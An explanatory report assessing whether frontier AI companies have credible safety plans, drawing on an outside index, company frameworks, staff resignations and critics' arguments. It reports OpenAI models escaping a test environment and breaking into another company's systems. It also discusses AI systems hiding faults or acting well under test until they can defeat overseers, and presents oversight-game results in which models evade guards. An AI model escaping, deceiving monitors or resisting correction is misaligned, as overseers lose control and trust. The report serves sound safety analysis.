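# The charge that frontier AI developers have no credible end-to-end safety plan

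## What the charge says, and what would count as a plan

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems say they intend to build systems that match people at most intellectual work, and then systems that surpass everyone. Many of their leaders also say such systems could do catastrophic harm. Critics, including some of the companies' own staff, charge that no company has published a safety plan that covers development from today's models to superintelligence and that outsiders could check.

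The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July 2026 assessment of nine companies, makes one concrete version of the charge. It concludes that the leading companies are moving toward transformative AI at unprecedented speed, "yet they lack credible plans to control it." Reviewers on its outside panel found "no explicit safety strategy" even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies that did best.

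Under the Institute's criteria, a company should have a technical agenda that is highly likely to solve the problem of controlling these systems, and should be able to show that it would detect a system working against its developers. It should state the conditions under which it would halt. It should have a road map for defending against attacks by terrorists or states before its models become critically dangerous. It should also describe who would govern superintelligence afterwards and how to stop insiders from using it to seize political power. The researchers also looked for numerical bounds on the risk that control fails, and found that none of the nine companies had published any.

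That list is demanding, and a company could fall well short of it while having a substantial part of a plan. The Institute is also not neutral, since one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Because the Institute works mainly from public material, supplemented by a survey, it often cannot tell a missing strategy from an unpublished one, so the charge is strictly about published plans. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Institute that it has an internal strategy for existential risk.

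### The terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses "general-purpose" to mean that one model can do a wide variety of tasks.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Forecasters set different thresholds for it. An April 2025 technical report from Google DeepMind's safety team took AGI to mean a system at roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, wants the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he proposes a test that very few skilled adults would pass. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he would train a system only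 on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work. In an article that europe.pub reposted, OpenAI describes it as AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI."

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, including in situations they cannot check. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down an AI system. Misalignment is the most discussed route to losing control, but OpenAI's leaders now treat the two as separate problems. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence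 Control Question* (2026). If they are right, a company that solved alignment would still need a plan for keeping its systems under human control.

A safety framework is a company's published policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models show in tests. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers a safeguard, and a pause commitment is a promise to stop training or release when the safeguard is not ready. A safety case is narrower than a framework. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. The DeepMind report describes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to do the harm, and in a control case, the developer argues that the surrounding safeguards would catch the model if it tried.

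Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release. Safety plans that begin at release don't cover it. The Future of Life Institute points out that internal deployment is usually the first time a highly capable system works for long periods in contact with the outside world. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Institute how its external testing relates to internal use, and it said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use."

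### The companies' own dates

A missing plan matters more the sooner the company expects to need it. A company that expected AGI to be thirty years away could reasonably leave the plan for later.

The leading firms expect AGI much sooner. In October 2026 Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away, which means 2028 or 2029. His estimate had been five to ten years in December 2025, and around 2030 or a little sooner in May 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Other outlets cite different earlier figures but agree that his timeline has shortened. Hassabis no longer runs DeepMind day to day. He became Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chairman in a change of role announced in August, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

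OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Altman's recent remarks are more about the pace of progress than about a particular year. On 1 December 2026 he told an Amazon Web Services conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, and that by the end of 2027 people's expectations of AI will have "totally changed" (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026). The day before, he and Brockman had called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

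A comparable but older forecast comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in January 2025 that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly every task in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal. That would mean 2027 or the start of 2028. The Future of Life Institute reports that many of the nine companies it graded expect AGI or superintelligence in two to five years.

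These forecasts come from people with a commercial interest in AI, and Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology seriously. Someone who doubts every date can still make the charge, because it relies on the companies' own premises. A developer that tells investors and governments to expect AGI by 2029 implies that its safety plan should be ready by then. But someone who doubts the dates cannot use them alone to argue that the lack of a plan is an emergency.

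### Seoul, and the frameworks that followed

The companies have promised something more modest than a plan for the whole transition. On 21 May 2024, at the opening of a summit in Seoul, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government, the signatories agreed that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. They also promised accountable governance and public transparency about their approach. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025.

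The commitments are voluntary, and the transparency promise is loose. Companies may withhold sensitive commercial information. They also agree to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and the public take part in assessing risk, so a company could meet that clause by saying that these groups take no part. There was already some reason to doubt voluntary pledges. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers had agreed to give testers access to their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

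In May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman acknowledged that "There's no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI," as quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. They were responding after two senior figures had left OpenAI complaining that safety was losing out to new products. Altman and Brockman trusted that they would learn from experience as they went.

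Companies did go on to publish frameworks, and a few had done so before Seoul, including Anthropic, which published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. But four of the nine companies in the Institute's index still had no published framework in June 2026, including the French developer Mistral, which had signed the Seoul commitments. Some American states have begun to turn the practice into law. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year.

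The summits and the codes of practice do not oblige anyone to publish the strategy for the whole transition that critics are asking for, so a company does not break a promise by lacking one. The Future of Life Institute itself notes that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address strategy for existential risk, but it grades companies on the subject because it regards planning for such risk as a pressing need.

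### Four kinds of document

Much of the quarrel over whether a plan exists comes from people pointing at different documents.

A research agenda describes the technical obstacles and how a group of researchers hopes to overcome them. Examples are DeepMind's April 2025 report and "Putting up Bumpers", a 2025 essay in which Sam Bowman of Anthropic proposes continuous testing and overlapping safety mechanisms. An agenda leaves open what the company will do if the research does not succeed in time. It also may not represent the company's position, which is why the Institute notes whether a document is a strategy declared by leadership or a proposal from members of a safety team.

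A safety framework sets out what a company says it will do when a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are the best known. A framework can require a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build, and it does not specify where that safeguard will come from.

Developers also publish reports on individual models, usually called system cards or model cards, which give the test results and the company's reasons for thinking release acceptable. Meta, for example, promises a "preparedness report" with each frontier release that covers the evaluations, the safeguards and the reasons for judging the remaining risk tolerable. Such a report doesn't cover the next model, which may be much more capable.

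In this report, an "end-to-end safety plan" means a strategy for the whole transition from today's models to superintelligence. It would cover what the company will do, on what evidence, who decides, and what happens if a step fails. It can draw on the other three kinds of document, and probably has to, but combining them isn't enough, because the hard part is working out the order of steps and the fallback for each one. Even if the strategy is good, the company might not follow it.

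The closest things to a plan that the companies have published are statements of outlook. Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) describes an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic future, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment" lists principles such as embracing uncertainty, layering defences and keeping humans in control. The Institute's researchers had access to both documents but recorded, for each company, that they found no explicit strategy explaining how it will ensure that AGI is controlled or aligned.

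### Five separable claims

That verdict is less simple than it looks. A few lines below it, the same evidence sheet refers to OpenAI's document as the company's "strategy". The researchers evidently did find something. What they did not find was an account of how. "They have no plan" is shorthand for at least five different claims, and each can be true of a company while others are false:

1. Existence: the company has published no strategy for the whole transition.
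2. Concreteness: it has published one, but the steps, thresholds and conditions are too vague for anyone to act on.
3. Checkability: people outside the company cannot tell whether it is following the strategy, or whether the evidence is as the company describes it.
4. Binding force: the company can rewrite the strategy or set it aside when keeping to it becomes costly.
5. Adequacy: the company could follow the strategy faithfully and people would still lose control.

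Critics switch between these claims, sometimes within a page. One reviewer for the index called Anthropic's mitigation plan "sensible but entirely inadequate." That is a claim about adequacy, and it assumes that a plan exists, which is in some tension with the finding that Anthropic has no explicit strategy.

The main reason to keep these claims apart is that they call for different evidence and different remedies. A company can quickly answer the claim that no plan exists by posting a document. To make the plan concrete, it has to commit to numbers or at least to observable conditions. Checking the plan requires access that the critics lack too. The Institute says that it cannot independently verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Changes in a plan's text over time show how binding it is. Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of its framework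 that in certain circumstances "we would put on hold further deployment or development". In the second, it wrote that a response "may involve" doing so, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such commitment. All of these versions are public, so the complaint is about how binding they are, not whether they exist. Publishing and auditing cannot settle whether a plan is adequate, because that depends on whether the technical methods work on systems that nobody has built yet.

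The OpenAI essay of November 2026, published after the index stopped taking evidence, shows that one text can answer some of the claims in the charge and not others. It proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and would require a developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI's leadership has therefore now published an outline that extends to superintelligence. The essay proposes measuring capability with perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. The company will publish its own perplexity over time, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), which would give outsiders something to track. But Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, and it depends partly on standards that other laboratories would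 have to share. Perplexity is also a limited test of whether the plan is adequate, because it may track how capable a model is, but a low score doesn't show whether people can still supervise it. The essay seems to allow for this, since it proposes that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the models, and it says that monitoring has become harder as capability has grown.

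## What current and former staff have said

People who work at a frontier company can sometimes tell whether a safety plan is missing or only unpublished, which the Future of Life Institute's researchers usually cannot. Several have spoken publicly since 2023, and in July 2026 more than a thousand signed a joint statement. Few said outright that no plan exists. More often they complained that a company was giving its safety work too few resources or shielding itself from criticism, or that nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI systems safe.

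### Superalignment: a plan with a deadline and a budget

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a plan to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead a new team. The company admitted that it had no way to control a superintelligent system. Its existing methods relied on people supervising a model's work, and it did not expect people to be able to reliably supervise models much smarter than themselves.

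OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a very large amount of computing power to align its more capable successors. OpenAI first had to be able to trust that system. Researchers would train it partly by using other AI systems to help judge work too difficult for people to judge alone. They would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models and check that their methods caught the worst cases.

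A footnote defined success as producing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. The plan for failure was much weaker. If the researchers fell short of very high confidence, OpenAI hoped their findings would help it and others to "plan appropriately", but it did not promise to stop or slow down.

The budget was also vaguer than it looked. A source told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never learned how OpenAI would count the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. Six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised share and that leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. The team did publish one notable experiment, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger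 one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members within the company.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Leike confirmed part of their account under his own name. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. The announcement can also be read as a looser promise that would be harder to break. OpenAI had pledged the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not exclusively to this team, and it expected other teams to contribute. More than three of the four years also remained. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company is keeping a promise that loose.

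Leike's other reasons for leaving were about priorities, which he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about for some time, until the two sides "reached a breaking point", according to Fortune (2024). He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He had co-led the team and asked for its resources, so he was well placed to know how the company treated it. His complaint supports the charge that developers' safety plans don't bind them. It doesn't show that the technical approach was wrong, and he went on to do alignment work at Anthropic.

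Altman and Brockman thanked him and said OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They also said there was no proven playbook, and called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theoretical methods for making future models safe. If he was right, OpenAI had replaced a plan that had a deadline with an open-ended way of working.

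### Warnings from 2024 and early 2025

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in April 2024, a month before Leike. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". Publishing a better document would not answer that criticism, because it is about the people in charge. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

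Some of those who resigned had a financial reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back vested equity (shares already earned) from anyone who criticised it publicly. Staff who refused to sign could also lose theirs. After Vox reported the terms, Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never used it and was changing the paperwork. If someone left before then and said nothing, their silence is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied.

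In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter called "A Right to Warn". Six of them withheld their names. According to The Hill, they argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so. They asked the companies not to make agreements that bar criticism over risk, and to support a culture of open criticism. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* adds that they wanted protection from retaliation. These requests would help outsiders check a company's plan by hearing from staff who disagree with it, so someone who thought their employer's plan was excellent could still have signed.

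William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that no one knew how to ensure that AGI would be safe and under control, and that he doubted OpenAI would be ready in time. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had spent four years at OpenAI, said in January 2025 that no laboratory had a solution to alignment, and that the faster they raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time.

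Both men were talking about the lack of a solution, but a company without a solution can still have a plan. In July 2023, OpenAI had no solution and published a plan for finding one. The two men's statements bear mostly on whether such plans are adequate, because if nobody knows how to align AGI, no company can show that its current strategy will be enough.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, studied how prepared the company and the world were. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready, and that the world wasn't ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He treated whether they were on track to be ready in time as a separate question. He thought the remaining gaps were large enough that he expected to work on AI policy for the rest of his career. OpenAI also disbanded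 his team and moved its members to other teams.

### Mrinank Sharma and "Pacing the Frontier"

Until 2026, most public criticism from departing staff concerned OpenAI. That February, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, where he had led the Safeguards Research Team. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He also wrote that the world was in peril from a series of interconnected crises, including AI. His remarks about pressure give some support to the claim that developers' commitments do not bind them, but they are too general to support much more. He did not comment on whether Anthropic had a safety plan.

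"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had far more signatories, with 1,134 at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 by September. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day and, in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter had signed anonymously.

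The signatories of the open letter asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reprints the text, which gives two reasons. Once AI systems automate AI research, capabilities may grow faster than people can understand or control them. Competition also presses every company and country not to slow down alone. The letter came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories wanted the option of a pause but did not ask anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI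 Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them: "they don't want a pause".

Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed the letter, and both their companies endorsed it. That makes it useful evidence about one part of an end-to-end plan, the fallback. A company might well say that everyone will slow down if alignment research falls behind, but company leaders have now signed a statement that the tools for doing so do not exist. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that "we need a plan for *how* we will do it if we need to", and that failing to make one would be negligent.

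In Seoul, the companies promised to hold back models that are too risky, and they did not make this promise conditional on what their rivals did. If competition makes it very hard to slow down alone, as the letter's signatories believe, it is reasonable to doubt that a company would keep the promise when doing so meant falling behind its rivals.

The signatures are weaker evidence of what each person fears. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as extremely dangerous, objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of recent security breaches, while signatories meant AI systems that escape control and displace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was the right way to get so many people to sign. Some signatories did give their reasons.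 Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." If he is right, even a company that follows its safety framework exactly would lack the evidence it most needs.

### Jacob Coxon and the replies from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon had also signed the letter. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Over three years at the two companies, he had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

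In a post quoted at length in Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." In his view, people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were racing to get there first because they trusted no one else to act responsibly. He argued that trying to "speedrun alignment" would require extraordinary confidence that no better course was available. He also thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities.

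Coxon's most sweeping claim was that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but his account of what he had seen at Anthropic was much more restrained. In an interview reported in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected it to come under pressure to do so, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His argument is a prediction about whether anything will bind the company to safety under that pressure. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and his work on pretraining made him better placed to see how fast capabilities were growing than to know the state of the company's alignment plans.

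Evan Hubinger is much better placed to know, because he leads alignment science at Anthropic. He replied that Coxon was right about the risk, which he put at more than 10% within the next decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he gave Anthropic credit for its efforts but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also called the company "not clearly on track" to solve it.

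Hubinger's remark is the most direct support from staff for the claim that no plan exists. Someone in his position would probably know of an internal plan, so the remark partly answers the objection that the companies may be keeping their plans private. But it covers only Anthropic, and only a plan for solving alignment. The company could still have a plan for what to do while alignment remains unsolved. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported him as saying that Anthropic was not on a path to a solution. His phrase "not clearly on track" is weaker, since it leaves open that the company may find one.

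According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger also said the risk from current models was low, but he was worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems help to build ever more capable successors. He had made the same distinction in an earlier essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, where he judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" and explained why he was still very worried about future ones.

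Samuel Marks, who leads oversight research at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them. "Insofar as there is a plan", he wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's systems.

Hubinger and Marks differ less than their wording suggests. Marks was describing AI developers in general, and what he seems reluctant to call a plan is a research strategy that nobody can promise will succeed. It closely resembles what OpenAI announced in July 2023, but has no deadline, budget or test of success. Individual researchers have filled in some of the detail, as Sam Bowman did in his checklist of what success would involve, but their proposals do not commit the company.

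Anthropic's spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, and said it supported a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models. None of this contradicts Hubinger, since the safeguards could be as strong as Anthropic says and the company could still have no plan for aligning superintelligence.

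### Reasons for caution

Axios reports that critics suspect OpenAI and Anthropic of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours them over smaller rivals. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. The suspicion is weak in his case because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. It is also a poor explanation of what Hubinger said. A claim that AI will soon be immensely powerful might attract investors, but it is harder to see why they would be pleased to hear that the company has no plan for controlling it. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic will also have to describe its risks in the prospectus for its share sale.

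A better objection is that the boldest warnings contain little that anyone can check. A writer for Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had offered no "receipts", and Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" while urging members of Congress to take them seriously. Attention is a poor guide to a statement's value as evidence. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024, according to Fortune (2026). But Leike was describing his own team's resources, so other people who knew the team could confirm or dispute his account, and Kahn found several who confirmed it.

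The people who speak up are also not a random sample. Andrew Trask compared the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" with each company's employee count on LinkedIn and found that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The employee counts include many people who don't work on research, and some of those who didn't sign may have agreed but worried about their jobs. Still, the statements show that serious concern is common among senior safety researchers, not that most employees share it.

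Some of those who stayed, including Leike, are more hopeful. Since joining Anthropic, he has argued that alignment is not solved but increasingly looks solvable. He thinks developers are doing a fairly good job of aligning today's models. He argues that if they can become really confident in a system somewhat short of superintelligence, they could run many copies of it as alignment researchers and do thousands of years' worth of research in a few months. He proposed this method at OpenAI in 2023, and his colleague Marks described it in 2026 with much less confidence that it would work.

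## Why outside researchers say the companies' approach does not amount to a plan

Unlike Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks at Anthropic, outside researchers cannot see what a company's alignment teams are doing. They base their case on how regulators treat other dangerous technologies, on general arguments about superintelligence, and on experiments with today's models. Some conclude that the companies have no plan, while others make the much stronger claim that no plan could work with present methods.

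### Russell's comparison with reactors and aircraft

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who sits on the Future of Life Institute's review panel, argues that anyone building a technology that could cause a disaster should first show that the chance of one is below a stated limit. Cumming (2025) quotes him in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* asking for proof that AI companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements." Instead, Russell said, the companies admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and "they can neither justify nor improve those numbers."

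The lack of justification for the numbers matters as much as their size. An engineer who can explain why a reactor has a given chance of melting down knows which pumps or valves contribute most to the risk and can replace them. When a chief executive puts the risk from AI at 10%, that is a personal judgement, and the company's researchers can't use it to work out what to fix.

Russell would make proof of safety a condition of release. In September 2026 he described this condition as "a barrier across the track", according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. Developers would have to demonstrate that a system had the necessary safety properties before releasing it, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. OpenAI's former safety lead draws a similar comparison and wants releases of frontier models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming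 planning," according to Chen (2026) in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

The American nuclear limits are looser than the one Russell asks for. In 1997, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed guidelines for decisions about individual plants that used a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Core damage means the fuel overheats badly, which need not release much radiation outside the plant. The NRC had earlier considered a limit of one in a million per year of operation for a large release of radioactive material, and its staff found this stricter than the agency's own health objectives. These figures are also less binding than the word "requirements" suggests. An NRC policy paper says that safety goals are not to be used "to make specific licensing decisions."

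Russell has used several figures for nuclear risk. In February 2026 he said that European plants must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million a year and that AI was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). That factor is correct if the risk from AI is 10% to 50% and the nuclear limit is one in 100 million, but with a limit of one in 10 million the factor would be one to five million. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives Russell's figure for a meltdown as one in a million a year. Russell also tends to compare an annual nuclear limit with estimates of the total risk from AI, not the risk per year.

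Russell's limit of one in a hundred million a year is easier to defend without the nuclear comparison. In Koch's account, it is roughly the risk of extinction that people might accept, like the risk from an asteroid. If losing control killed all eight billion people, that limit would mean about 80 expected deaths a year, while the NRC's core damage figure would mean 800,000. Russell's inconsistencies don't help the companies much, because a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would still be about 100 times the core damage figure, the loosest of these limits.

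A better reply on the companies' behalf is that aviation regulators had accident records to calculate from. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the industry estimated from these records that faults in aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every 10 million flying hours, and it aimed for fewer than one. It assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible faults that could each cause a fatal accident, so it limited each fault to about one occurrence in a billion flying hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular on system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on justifying the assumptions, data and methods behind such calculations.

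Nuclear engineers have few meltdowns to count, so they estimate how often individual components fail and work out which combinations of failures would damage the core. AI developers can't do the same for a language model, because they don't know all the ways its training could go wrong or how often each would occur. They also lack an agreed definition of "safe". Russell conceded in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that it is hard to say exactly what the word means for AI, but fairly easy for an aircraft.

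This explains why AI companies cannot yet meet Russell's standard, but it doesn't show that they can safely proceed without meeting it. Investigators could learn from plane crashes because each one killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to study. If people lost control of a superintelligence, they might not be able to study what went wrong.

### The argument that there is no second try

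Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, make this difficulty central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train an AI system until it behaves well on the tasks they can check, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, so it may end up with aims they did not intend. They can notice and correct the resulting bad behaviour while the system is weak, but a system that can defeat its overseers can also prevent the correction.

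On this argument, developers cannot rely on trial and error once a system is dangerous enough for mistakes to be fatal. Their methods have to work the first time they are used on such a system. A weak system with bad aims may behave well simply because it could not get away with anything else, so good results on weaker systems are limited evidence that the methods will work. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it could get away with behaving badly.

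The obvious reply is that capability may rise in steps small enough to learn from. The last system people can control might closely resemble the first one they can't, so developers could study the earlier system's faults and use it to help supervise the later one. The review *I enjoyed most of IABIED* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares say almost nothing about this period, in which researchers might become much more experienced at working with AI. *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, traces the basic story of their book to online writing from 2005 to 2008, long before today's language models.

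Defenders of the book's argument don't think gradual progress removes the problem. One of them, commenting on *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts a time when people can learn from failures with a time when "failure kills the observer", and adds that "continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them."

The risk of generalising from tested AI systems to more capable ones depends partly on the size of the step. A builder whose bridges have stood at 100, 110 and 120 metres has good reason to expect the same design to work at 130, but much less reason to expect it to work at 1,000. The comparison fails if AI systems learn to hide their faults until no one can stop them, which bridges cannot do. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether systems just below the dangerous level will show the faults that matter. Small steps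 help a great deal if they do, but otherwise developers could take many small steps and learn the wrong lesson from each.

What will happen before the first superhuman system is unsettled, and Lawfare's review lists it among three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open. The others are how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) question whether the book offers the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They have a stake in the answer, since critics tell them that their own work will destroy the world. But their charge that the book's case is unfalsifiable identifies a real weakness. If good behaviour in weaker systems counts for little, it is hard to say what observation before superintelligence would show that Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong.

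Someone can reject the book's conclusion and still accept that a company should explain why its tests on weaker systems would carry over to stronger ones, and how large a jump in capability it will allow between tests.

### Putting numbers on oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, was one of the four researchers. They considered a chain of supervision in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. OpenAI's 2023 plan relied on a similar chain, and so does the approach Marks described at Anthropic.

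The researchers treated supervision as a contest between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. They scored both sides with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. If it is 400 points behind, its chance falls to one in 11, or about 9%.

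Each model received two ratings for each game, one for each role, because a model that is good at hiding things may be bad at finding them. The researchers compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise steadily, and level off once the model had mastered it. A simple counting game fitted that pattern fairly well. They then ran four games that more closely resemble oversight.

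| Game | What the Guard has to do | As general ability rose | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one secret killer through discussion and votes | Both sides improved, the Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two arguing models is right | Judges improved, debaters stayed level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for a hidden flaw that another model put into a program | Both sides improved, the Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
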